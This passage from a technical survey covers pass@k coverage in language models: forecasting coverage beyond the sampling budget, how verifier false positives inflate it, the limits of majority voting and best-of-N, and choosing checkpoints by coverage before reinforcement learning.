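The simplest method is to estimate pass@k for $k$ up to $n$, fit a curve and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, list several faults in this method. Ordinary regression assumes independent errors with equal variance, but the points on the curve all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some points are noisier than others. Coverage on the benchmark also may not follow a power law, or may follow one only at values of $k$ beyond the sampling budget.

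That last fault can be serious. Suppose the true failure rate is $0.9/k + 0.1/k^{0.2}$, where the first term dominates at small $k$ and the second at large $k$. Extending a straight line on logarithmic axes through the values at $k = 1$ and $k = 10$ gives a forecast of 0.36% failure at $k = 1{,}000$, but the true rate is 2.6%.

In Kazdan and colleagues' tests, regression often forecast coverage above 100%. But the regression they describe fits a straight line to the logarithm of coverage. Brown and colleagues' formula can't exceed 100%, so this result doesn't count against that formula.

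The alternative is to fit the distribution of $p$ and calculate the curve from it. Schaeffer and colleagues did this by sorting the observed success rates into bins. Kazdan and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found that the binning exaggerated the number of very hard problems and made forecasts too low. Their replacement works directly with the counts:

1. For each problem $i$, record the number of samples $n_i$ and the number of correct ones $c_i$.
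2. Assume that $p$ follows a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Each count then follows a beta-binomial distribution. Choose the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts most likely.
3. Forecast the failure rate as $B(\alpha, \beta + k)/B(\alpha, \beta)$, where $B$ is the beta function.

With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the beta distribution is uniform and the forecast is $1/(k+1)$, as before. For large $k$ the forecast is always a power law with exponent $\alpha$.

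Kazdan and colleagues also give each new sample to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the problem with the fewest attempts. Extra samples on an unsolved problem can show whether it is hard rather than impossible for the model, whereas whether an easy problem has $p = 0.25$ or $p = 0.75$ makes no difference to coverage at $k = 1{,}000$. The beta-binomial method can use such data because it allows a different $n_i$ for each problem.

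In one simulation, Kazdan and colleagues spread 256 samples over 64 problems with uniformly distributed $p$ and forecast coverage at $k = 1{,}000$. The typical error was about 17 percentage points with binning and 0.4 with the beta-binomial fit. Sampling the hardest problems first cut these errors to about 5 and 0.2 points. This simulation favors the beta-binomial fit because a uniform distribution is a beta distribution. On real logs of mathematics, programming and jailbreaking attempts, the fit combined with hardest-first sampling still came closest to the measured curves, but they couldn't isolate how much the choice of problems had contributed.

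An ordinary beta distribution can't represent a group of problems that the model can never solve, so they also tried a version with a separate point mass at $p = 0$. None of the tests on real data could go past 10,000 samples per problem, but some developers care about sample counts several orders of magnitude higher.

### What a fixed number of samples leaves open

All these forecasts depend on an assumed shape for the distribution of $p$. Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that collecting more problems generally can't remove this dependence.

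With $n$ samples per problem, the data give the share of problems with $0, 1, \ldots, n$ successes. These shares determine only the first $n$ moments of the distribution of $p$, which are the averages of $p, p^2, \ldots, p^n$. Pass@k is the average of a polynomial of degree $k$ in $p$, so these moments are enough to compute it when $k \le n$. For larger $k$, it also depends on higher moments, which the data do not determine except in special cases where the first $n$ moments determine the whole distribution.

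Two benchmarks can have the same expected results with three samples per problem but very different coverage with more. Suppose $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1 on the first benchmark, while on the second, half the problems have $p = 0.211$ and half have $p = 0.789$. On both, exactly a quarter of the problems are expected to show each of 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes, so three samples per problem can't distinguish them, even with a million problems. But with 20 samples, the expected share of problems with no correct sample is 4.8% on the first and 0.43% on the second. With 100 samples, it is 1% on the first and about two in a hundred billion on the second. Singh and Singh build such a pair for 64 samples per problem.

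To see how much this matters in practice, they treated the success rates over 10,000 samples in Brown and colleagues' released logs as the true distribution of $p$. They then calculated every failure rate at $k = 1{,}000$ that would be consistent with perfect knowledge of the counts at a smaller $n$.

| Model and problems | Failure rate at $k = 1{,}000$ | Possible range from $n = 16$ | Possible range from $n = 64$ |
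|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

At $n = 16$, the ratio of the top of the range to the bottom varies from 1.5 on CodeContests to over 2,600 for the larger model on MATH. In percentage points, however, CodeContests has the widest range, at 27 points, while the others span 17 or less. The ranges at $n = 64$ are narrow, but they assume that the share of problems with each count is known exactly, and a real evaluation of 128 problems only estimates these shares.

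The logs also provide a test of beta-binomial forecasts. The method was fitted to the counts at $n = 64$, with a small correction for problems that had no successes. For the smaller model on MATH, it forecast 8.7% failure, and the reference value was 6.6%. On GSM8K it forecast 0.001%, and the reference value was 0.21%. All the failure on GSM8K came from a single problem with $p = 0.0013$, while every other problem had $p$ above 0.2, and no beta distribution has that shape. The GSM8K forecast was too low by a factor of about 200, although the error in coverage was only about 0.2 percentage points.

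### A bound that needs no assumed shape

Singh and Singh also give a confidence bound that is simple to compute. It uses only the number of tasks with no successes, and it assumes that the tasks are a random sample from a wider class. Take an invented evaluation of 128 tasks with 16 samples each, in which 28 tasks have no correct sample. The observed failure rate at $k = 16$ is 28/128, or 21.9%. The standard exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for a proportion gives a range from $l = 15.1\%$ to $u = 30.0\%$. For any $k$ of at least 16, the failure rate then lies between

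$$l^{\,k/16} \quad \text{and} \quad u.$$

The upper end applies if each task is either impossible or certain to succeed, so that more samples never help. The lower end applies if all tasks have the same $p$. It is $0.151^2$, or 2.3%, at $k = 32$, and $0.151^{62.5}$, which is effectively zero, at $k = 1{,}000$.

Suppose that the best-fitting beta distribution has $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.6$. In terms of coverage, the results would be:

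| Samples per task | Direct estimate | Beta-binomial forecast | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 78% | 78% | 70% to 85% |
| 32 | none | 83% | 70% to 98% |
| 1,000 | none | 96% | 70% to 100% |

The bound is wide partly because it ignores all tasks with at least one success. The counts from those tasks would normally rule out a single shared $p$, for example. Singh and Singh describe how to use all the counts for a tighter interval but haven't implemented the method.

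A report that gave only the 96% would leave out a lot. Singh and Singh recommend keeping direct estimates separate from forecasts, giving a range that doesn't depend on an assumed shape, and stating how well the forecasting method predicted held-out samples. The report should also give the number of tasks with no successes, because it shows how much the forecast depends on tasks the language model hasn't yet solved. In the invented evaluation, one could check the method by fitting the forecasting model to 4 samples per task and comparing its forecast with the measured coverage at 16. That would test only a fourfold extrapolation, whereas the forecast for 1,000 samples is a 62-fold one.

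## Telling correct samples from incorrect ones

Measured coverage depends on the verifier as well as the model. If the verifier accepts wrong samples, it overestimates coverage, and taking more samples makes the overestimate worse. Even when the measurement is right, someone still has to find the correct sample among the incorrect ones, which can be harder than generating it.

### How false positives inflate coverage

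Suppose a model never solves a certain problem, but the verifier accepts each wrong sample with chance $\varepsilon$. After $k$ independent samples, the problem counts as solved with chance

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, this probability is 63% after 100 samples. Lucky guesses have the same effect. With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, the formula gives the 64% chance of guessing an AIME answer in 1,024 tries.

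The average of $\varepsilon$ over a benchmark isn't enough to correct for this. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% on every problem, 63% of the unsolvable problems look solved after 100 samples. If $\varepsilon$ is 20% on one problem in twenty and zero on the rest, the average is still 1%, but only about 5% of the unsolvable problems look solved. Weak unit tests are probably closer to the second case, since a missing test affects one problem and lets the same mistake through every time.

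Even when $\varepsilon$ is small, a large share of the accepted samples can be wrong. According to *Odds Law* (2026), acceptance multiplies the odds that a sample is correct by $r/\varepsilon$, where $r$ is the chance that the verifier accepts a correct sample. With $r = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the odds rise a hundredfold. On a problem with $p = 0.5$, 99% of the accepted samples are then correct. With $p = 0.01$ only half of them are, and with $p = 0.001$ only 9%. At large $k$, most newly solved problems have a low $p$. Randomly chosen passes come mainly from easy problems, so an audit of them will overstate the share of accepted samples that are correct on the low-$p$ problems, which matter most for coverage.

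### How often wrong solutions pass

Audits of coding benchmarks usually report the share of accepted solutions that are wrong rather than $\varepsilon$ itself. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected 11,041 patches (proposed code changes) from 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the fix had to convert a database password to a string. The original test used only passwords that were already strings, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

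Other audits found lower rates. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that covered 877 passing patches from three systems. When the auditors ran all the developers' tests instead of the benchmark's selection, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. An automated comparison found that 260 patches behaved differently from the reference solution, which doesn't prove them wrong. The auditors inspected 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51.

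For self-contained programming problems, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that 4 of 216 passing solutions that differed from the reference (1.9%) were wrong. It also cites a rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101 examples from LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. There is no standard false-positive rate to subtract from a coverage figure, so the rate has to be measured for the benchmark and samples in question.

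Verifiers also reject some correct samples, which lowers coverage. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests test suites on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and for 35 of 122 problems at least one solution failed. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had flaky tests, which can give different results for the same patch. Flaky tests can also raise coverage, because each additional sample is another chance for an incorrect patch to pass. When an answer key is wrong, the verifier rejects correct answers and accepts any sample with the same wrong answer as the key.

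### Three ways to reduce the error

The most direct check is to read some of the accepted samples, ideally from problems with only one or two successes, where a false positive is most likely and affects coverage most. Brown and colleagues read 105 accepted solutions to grade-school problems by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On problems the model solved at least 75% of the time, the reasoning was sound in all 30 solutions. On problems it solved at most 10% of the time, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 15. Of the other four, one was flawed and three came from a problem with a wrong answer key. The earlier $3/n$ bound applies here too, so if 60 randomly chosen accepted samples contain no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 5%.

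Stronger tests can check every sample, but they are difficult to write well. Yu and colleagues had a language model write tests for lines of code that the reference patch affects but the existing tests never ran. They then had a model write subtly wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. Such tests can also reject correct patches. Wu, Feng and colleagues report that, before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 with new tests tied to details of the reference patch, and revised or removed those tests. The 19.8% comes from the revised tests, though some of the rejected patches may still be valid alternatives.

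The third option is to count a problem as solved only if at least two samples pass. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, use this rule for image generators, whose automatic graders sometimes accept an image that doesn't match the prompt. With $c$ passes in $n$ samples, the estimated chance that $k$ samples include at least two passes is

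$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} - \frac{c\,\binom{n-c}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The last term subtracts the probability of exactly one pass. For an unsolvable problem with $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ and 256 samples, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%, and the chance of at least two is 2.8%. Requiring two passes also excludes some solvable problems. A problem with $p = 1\%$ and no false positives yields at least one correct sample 92% of the time, but at least two only 73% of the time. The rule helps little when $\varepsilon$ is large. At $\varepsilon = 1\%$, an unsolvable problem also yields at least two passes 73% of the time.

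Wang, Wu and colleagues applied the rule to nine comparisons in which one model or setting led with few samples and the other overtook it with more. In eight of the nine, the other still overtook it, but this took twice as many samples as before. In the ninth, the crossover had originally occurred only at the full 256 samples, and it no longer occurred under the rule.

They also estimated $\varepsilon$ directly by grading images against the wrong prompts. One grader accepted 1 of 3,200 mismatched pairs. Even at that rate, a prompt with no correct samples would have a 7.7% chance of at least one pass in 256 samples, with an upper confidence limit of 32%. The same method would work for mathematics if each answer were graded against another problem's key. It measures accidental matches but misses the near-correct outputs that a verifier is most likely to wrongly accept.

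### Selecting with proof checkers and tests

When coverage is high, the remaining task is to identify a correct sample. A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to doing this perfectly. It checks every step of a formal proof, so the first sample it accepts is almost certainly a valid proof of the formal statement, though that statement may not capture the intended problem. Practically all coverage is therefore usable when a proof checker is available.

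Unit tests are weaker. Suppose $p = 0.01$, the tests accept every correct program and 1% of wrong ones, and the user picks at random among the accepted programs.

| Samples | True coverage | Coverage according to the tests | Chance of picking a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 18% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 44% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 100% | 50% |

With 10 samples, the tests do almost as well as a perfect verifier. With 1,000, about half the accepted programs are wrong, and further sampling doesn't change the proportion. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves a general bound: if the verifier accepts every correct sample, the loss compared with perfect selection is at most $N\varepsilon$ for $N$ samples. The loss is therefore small when there are few samples, but with many, performance stops improving.

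Running the verifier several times on each candidate may not raise the limit on how accurately it can select correct samples. Repeated verdicts from a model acting as judge aren't independent, and if the judge accepts most wrong answers most of the time, a majority vote over its verdicts will accept those answers even more often than a single verdict does.

Many new software tasks have no ready-made tests, so a model writes those too. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated such tests on 619 tasks with 82,579 candidate patches. The best configuration wrote tests that failed on the buggy program and passed on the reference fix for 59.3% of the tasks. The tests also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every sampled incorrect one for only 9.2% of the tasks. The official benchmark tests determined which patches counted as correct, so errors in those tests carry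 over to these results.

Flawed tests can still be useful if they are weighted well. *ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) holds out one test, ranks the candidate programs by the remaining tests, and checks whether highly ranked programs tend to pass the held-out test. A test that agrees with the ranking gets more weight, and the method doesn't require knowing which programs are correct. The evaluation on HumanEval used about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem, all generated by the old GPT-3.5-Turbo. The top-ranked program was correct for 84.2% of the problems, compared with 80.5% when every test had equal weight. The method could fail if most of the tests reflect the same misreading of the task as the incorrect programs.

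Tests that helped to choose or revise a solution can't provide an independent estimate of its quality. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe an experiment in which 229 patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed model-written tests, but 50 of them (22%) failed held-out tests. After the system revised its patches in response to the model-written tests, 251 passed those tests, but 64 of them (26%) failed the held-out ones.

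### Majority voting and its ceiling

Without a checker, the simplest method is to sample many times and return the most common final answer, which is known as majority voting or self-consistency. In 2024, Brown and colleagues compared it with two methods that use a reward model, a model trained to score responses. Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring sample, and the other method weights each sample's vote by its score. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest improvement from any of the three selection methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

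Part of that gap may consist of lucky final answers, which count towards coverage without a valid solution. But voting would have limited accuracy even with a perfect answer key, because as the number of samples grows, the most common answer settles on the model's most probable answer. For example, if the right answer has 20% of the probability, one wrong answer has 30%, and the remaining half is spread so thinly that no other answer ever repeats, voting over many samples will almost always pick the wrong answer.

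| Samples | Pass@k | Chance that the vote is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 32% |
| 50 | 99.999% | 16% |
| 500 | effectively 100% | under 0.1% |

Voting helps at first because it eliminates the scattered answers. After that, more samples only make the 30% answer more certain to win.

On a whole benchmark, voting accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems for which the model's most probable answer is correct. *When More Sampling Hurts* measures this for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems. Coverage reached 88% with 256 samples per problem, while voting accuracy leveled off at about 45% after roughly 64. The correct answer had an absolute majority on only 20% of the problems. On the other problems where voting succeeded, the wrong answers were scattered enough for the correct one to win with less than half the votes.

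Because voting depends on how the wrong answers are distributed, it can get worse even when a model becomes more accurate per sample. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) studied power sampling in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. This method raises the probability of each complete response to a power, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, a model might have three different responses that reach the right answer, each with probability 10%, and one response with a wrong answer at 14%, with the remaining probability spread over many rare responses that give different wrong answers. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling increases the share of correct samples from 30% to 44%, but the single wrong response rises from 14% to 56%, so the vote changes from right to wrong. In the experiments, power sampling lowered the scores of multi-sample selection in seven of nine combinations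 of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points.

Voting also requires answers that can be compared. Two correct programs or proofs may have almost no lines in common, so counting identical outputs doesn't work for them.

### Best-of-N with perfect and imperfect scores

If every correct sample scores higher than every wrong one, best-of-N fails only when all $N$ samples are wrong, which has probability $(1-p)^N$. This is at most $e^{-Np}$, and $e^{-x}$ is never more than $1/(ex)$, so

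$$(1-p)^N \le \frac{1}{eNp} \le \frac{1}{Np}.$$

Averaging over prompts gives the first section's guarantee that the failure rate is at most $C/N$, where $C$ is the response coverage. $N = 20C$ samples per prompt are therefore enough to keep failures below 5%. Keeping the factor of $e$ makes the bound much tighter in some cases. For the first section's pair of prompts, it lowers the bound at $N = 100$ from 51% to 18.8%, close to the true failure rate of 18.3%.

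Increasing $N$ can make best-of-N less accurate when the reward model is imperfect. Suppose a model answers correctly 20% of the time, and the reward model ranks responses properly except that it scores one wrong response in every thousand samples above all correct ones. Best-of-N then succeeds if the samples include a correct response and none of the overrated ones, which has probability $0.999^N - 0.799^N$. That is 88% for 10 samples and peaks at 97% for 24. It falls to 37% for 1,000 samples and below 1% for 5,000, even though the samples almost certainly include a correct response. If a pass/fail verifier's only errors were accepting the same rare responses, they would only tie with the correct ones, and choosing at random among accepted samples would give an accuracy that levels off at 99.5%.

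Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version. They compare best-of-N with some better way of responding to the prompt, $\pi^\star$, and define the coverage coefficient $C^\star$ as the average of $\pi^\star(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ over the responses that $\pi^\star$ gives. If $\pi^\star$ is the base model restricted to its correct responses, the ratio is always $1/p$, and so is $C^\star$. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's samples. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough $N$, the expected loss of reward compared with $\pi^\star$ is at most about

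$$\frac{C^\star}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term shrinks because more samples are more likely to include a good one. The second grows because more samples also include more of the rare responses that the reward model may badly overrate. This growth isn't just an artifact of a loose bound, since they also construct cases in which the loss really does increase in this way. The best $N$ is roughly $(C^\star/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})^{2/3}$, but in practice both quantities are usually unknown for a given prompt.

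Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much a high score can raise the probability of returning a rare response. It sets a threshold from the scores of one batch of samples, then accepts each sample in a second batch with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. With rewards between 0 and 1, no response becomes more than about $1/\beta$ times as likely as under the base model, where the user chooses $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a one-in-a-thousand response could be returned at most about 1% of the time, however high its score. The performance guarantee for a fixed $\beta$ doesn't weaken as $N$ grows. In tests on grade-school mathematics with one reward model, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while that of InferenceTimePessimism didn't fall. The best $\beta$ still depends on the same two unknown quantities.

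### What newer verifiers achieve

Combining many weak verifiers can recover much of the coverage that voting leaves unused. Weaver, a system from Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, uses 33 reward models and language models acting as judges. It works as follows:

1. Turn each verifier's scores into accept or reject votes, and drop the verifiers that carry little information.
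2. Estimate how accurate each remaining verifier is from how often it agrees with the others. This assumes that the verifiers err independently once the true label is fixed. A small labelled set, 1% of the questions, supplies the overall share of correct responses.
3. Combine the votes into a probability that each response is correct, with more weight on the more accurate verifiers, and return the response with the highest probability.

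The table shows the results for 100 responses per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The average covers MATH500, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and two sets of exam questions.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority voting | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Ten reward models, equal weights | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
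| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Coverage (pass@100) | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Weighting the verifiers equally did worse than voting, so the gain came from how the verifiers were chosen and weighted, not just from having more of them. But three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a response can be right by elimination or luck, and 100 samples give the model many chances. MATH500 is the better test of whether Weaver can find correct solutions, and on it Weaver closed about two thirds of the gap between voting and coverage.

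Running all the verifiers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's combined scores. This model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%, although they trained it on questions from the same benchmarks they tested it on.

Weaver did worse on a set of difficult competition problems, where few of the sampled responses were correct. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports a similar limit for a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. Weighting votes by the reward model's scores beat plain majority voting in every version of the experiment. But on questions where the majority answer had been wrong before training, best-of-32 with the same reward model chose a correct answer only 15% to 21% of the time, depending on the training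 method. A model can also judge its own samples, which requires no second model but raises other problems, discussed in a later section.

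## Choosing a starting model by its coverage

No selection method can find a correct sample that the model never produced, so the choice of model matters. Developers often have many candidates, because training software saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. They usually choose the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text or the highest pass@1, but either one can have poor coverage.

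### Why loss and pass@1 don't settle the choice

The loss in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log$ of the probability the model assigns to the text in the data. It exceeds its lowest possible value by the KL divergence between the data distribution and the model, so a lower loss means a lower KL divergence.

Suppose every problem has two plausible answers, X and Y. X is right for 90% of the problems and Y for the rest. The model can't distinguish the two kinds of problem, so it can learn only how much probability to give X.

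| Probability of X | KL | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 82% | 96.5% |

The second model has the lowest KL possible here and much better pass@1. But with 10 samples it fails on 3.5% of the problems, while the first fails on 0.1%.

### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure that separates these two models. Draw a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ from the data distribution $\pi_D$. The coverage profile of a model $\hat\pi$ is the probability that $y$ is at least $N$ times likelier in the data than under the model:

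$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) = P\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

A smaller value of $\text{Cov}_5$ is better. The first model above gives every right answer a probability of 0.5, so the ratio is always 2 and $\text{Cov}_5 = 0$. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 on a tenth of the problems, where the ratio is 10, so $\text{Cov}_5 = 10\%$.

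A small profile guarantees that best-of-N succeeds, as long as the scores are accurate. Suppose that, for one prompt, every response in a target distribution is correct and $\text{Cov}_M \le 1/2$ with the target in place of the data. At least half of the target's probability then lies on responses that are less than $M$ times rarer under the model than under the target. The model's success probability $p$ is therefore at least $1/(2M)$, and the chance that $2M\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ samples all fail is at most $\varepsilon$. For $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, that is 921 samples. Over many prompts, Chen, Huang and colleagues show that the reward is at most $\text{Cov}_M + \varepsilon$ below the target's.

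When the profile is large, there is always some task on which best-of-N does badly. One example is a task that rewards only responses at least $2N$ times rarer under the model than under the target. One sample from the model succeeds at most $1/(2N)$ times as often as one from the target, so $N$ samples from the model succeed at most half as often as one from the target. The loss is therefore at least half of $\text{Cov}_{2N}$. This is a worst case, and best-of-N may do well on a task that also rewards more common responses.

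A good profile relative to the data helps only if the data contains correct responses. If 10% of the data's responses are correct and 1% are uncovered, the uncovered responses could all be correct, which would leave a tenth of the correct responses uncovered.

### What KL divergence can guarantee

KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the ratio in the profile, and a low average limits how often the ratio can be large. For $N$ above $e$, with natural logarithms,

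$$\text{Cov}_N \le \frac{\text{KL}}{\log(N/e)}.$$

For KL = 2 and $N = 1{,}000$, the bound is $2/5.91 = 0.34$, so at most 34% of the data's responses are at least 1,000 times rarer under the model than in the data. Lowering the bound to 5% would require an $N$ of about $6 \times 10^{17}$.

The bound becomes useless for long outputs because the KL of a response is the sum of its tokens' contributions. If each token contributes 0.01, a 200-token response has a KL of 2 and a 2,000-token response has a KL of 20. At $N = 1{,}000$, the bound for the 2,000-token response is 3.4, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

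Coverage can still be good when KL is huge. Chen, Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads, and a model that estimates that chance from the share of heads in its training data. With 500 flips, there is a 61% chance that the data contains no heads. The model then gives heads a probability of zero, which makes the KL infinite. But heads are the only outcome it fails to cover, so its coverage profile is just 0.1% for every $N$ from 2 up. With 10,000 flips, the estimate is at least half the true value about 97% of the time, in which case the profile is zero for every $N$ above 2.

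Their main theorem extends this to next-token training in general. Its bound on the profile doesn't depend explicitly on response length, and the main term shrinks as $1/\log N$. Coverage generalizes faster than cross-entropy, which they call the coverage principle. This means that a model needs less training data for good coverage on new prompts than for low loss. Because the loss is logarithmic, a training response that is $N$ times rarer under a candidate model than under the data distribution adds about $\log N$ to that candidate's loss, so a candidate with many such responses can't be the best fit.

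An experiment on finding paths through graphs shows how KL and the coverage profile can differ. Chen, Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In 5% of the graphs, half of those layers offered a choice between two nodes, and the rule for choosing was too hard to learn. Longer paths had more of these choices, and the final KL rose in proportion to path length. The coverage profile didn't rise, since these graphs could never add more than 5 percentage points to it.

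### When lower KL means worse coverage

The theorem assumes that some available model matches the data distribution exactly. Another graph experiment shows what can happen when the model can't learn to match it. Each graph had four valid paths, and the fine-tuning data included only one of them. One rule determined that path for 90% of the graphs, and the opposite rule determined it for the other 10%. Which rule applied depended on a calculation from the prompt that the model couldn't learn, much as with X and Y above.

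KL fell throughout fine-tuning. The coverage profile was best partway through, when the model covered both kinds of graph, and then got worse as the model moved probability towards the more common rule. Across checkpoints, KL and the profile predicted pass@N about equally well for small $N$, but the profile predicted it better for large $N$.

Nobody can compute the profile directly for ordinary data, because the true probabilities in $\pi_D$ are unknown. Chen, Huang and colleagues therefore propose a tournament between checkpoints:

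1. Compute the probability that each checkpoint gives to each response in a held-out set.
2. For each checkpoint and each rival, find the share of responses that are at least $N$ times likelier under the rival.
3. Take each checkpoint's worst share against any rival, and choose the checkpoint for which this is smallest.

With the two models in the table and $N = 5$, the second model's worst share is 10%, because whenever the right answer is Y, the first model gives it five times the probability that the second does. The first model's worst share is zero, so it wins even though the second has the lower loss. In the graph experiment, the tournament also chose checkpoints with better pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL. The tournament needs no new samples and no verifier, but it can't detect a response that all the checkpoints miss.

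### How fine-tuning can lower coverage

Supervised fine-tuning can raise pass@1 while lowering coverage. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B for four passes (epochs) over the MATH training problems. Between the first epoch and the fourth, pass@1 on the test problems rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, while coverage fell from 65.2% to 44.5% with 256 samples and from 82.5% to 63.0% with about 4,000. The model gave final answers without reasoning, so much of its coverage probably came from plausible guesses.

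The proposed explanation is overconfidence. Training rewards the model for putting more probability on the answers in the data, and it comes to put equally high probability on its answers to new problems, which are often wrong. When they are wrong, further samples mostly repeat them.

In the experiment, the probability of the model's greedy answer (the one it gives at temperature zero) rose over training, and only a small portion of its most confident answers were correct. By the end of the first epoch, training on the easiest problems was already lowering coverage on the test set. To counter this, Chen, Raventós and colleagues replace the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the training answer, with $-\log(1-(1-p)^N)$. This loss is almost flat once $p$ is well above $1/N$, so training does little to increase the model's confidence further.

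### Predicting the result of reinforcement learning

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) ran the largest practical test in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They fine-tuned hundreds of models in different ways, then trained them with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of RLVR that draws a group of samples per prompt and scores each against the group's average. More fine-tuning often improved accuracy before reinforcement learning but not after it. For example, a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model gained accuracy for up to four epochs of fine-tuning, but its accuracy after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. Fine-tuning on the shortest solutions also raised accuracy quickly, but led to worse results after reinforcement learning than fine-tuning on a random selection.

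The table shows how well two measurements taken before reinforcement learning predicted the models' ranking by final average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the predicted ranking matched the final one exactly.

| What varied in fine-tuning | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and epochs | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.92 |
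| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Loss on held-out fine-tuning examples also predicted the results when only the amount of data and the number of epochs varied. Losses aren't comparable between models trained on different datasets, since each dataset has its own typical loss. Kang and colleagues suggest discarding checkpoints with both low accuracy and high held-out loss, and ranking the rest by pass@64.

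These correlations may overstate how well pass@64 predicts final scores in general. They leave out the Qwen3 models, whose final scores barely differed, and all the tasks were mathematical. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found no significant correlation between accuracy before and after GRPO at any $k$ it tested. Some fine-tuning still helped, even on just eight corrupted examples, apparently because it taught the model the expected format. But *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to pre-training checkpoints and found that those with higher pass@k beforehand generally had higher pass@k afterwards.

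Two checkpoints can also have similar pass@64 but respond differently to training. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for between 1 and 5.8 epochs. Pass@64 stayed between 90% and 93%, and pass@1 rose from 15% to 19%. But during GRPO, the best pass@10 was 81% for the checkpoint with the least fine-tuning and 48% for the one with the most. The gap was much smaller (60% against 55%) in a final evaluation with 128 samples per problem. By then, GRPO had lowered pass@10 for all five checkpoints. In a second model family, DeepSeek-Coder, more fine-tuning did not cause this harm.

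Aphale and Liu point to groups that teach the model nothing. If all $g$ samples in a group are correct or all are incorrect, none of them differs from the group's average and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. This happens with probability

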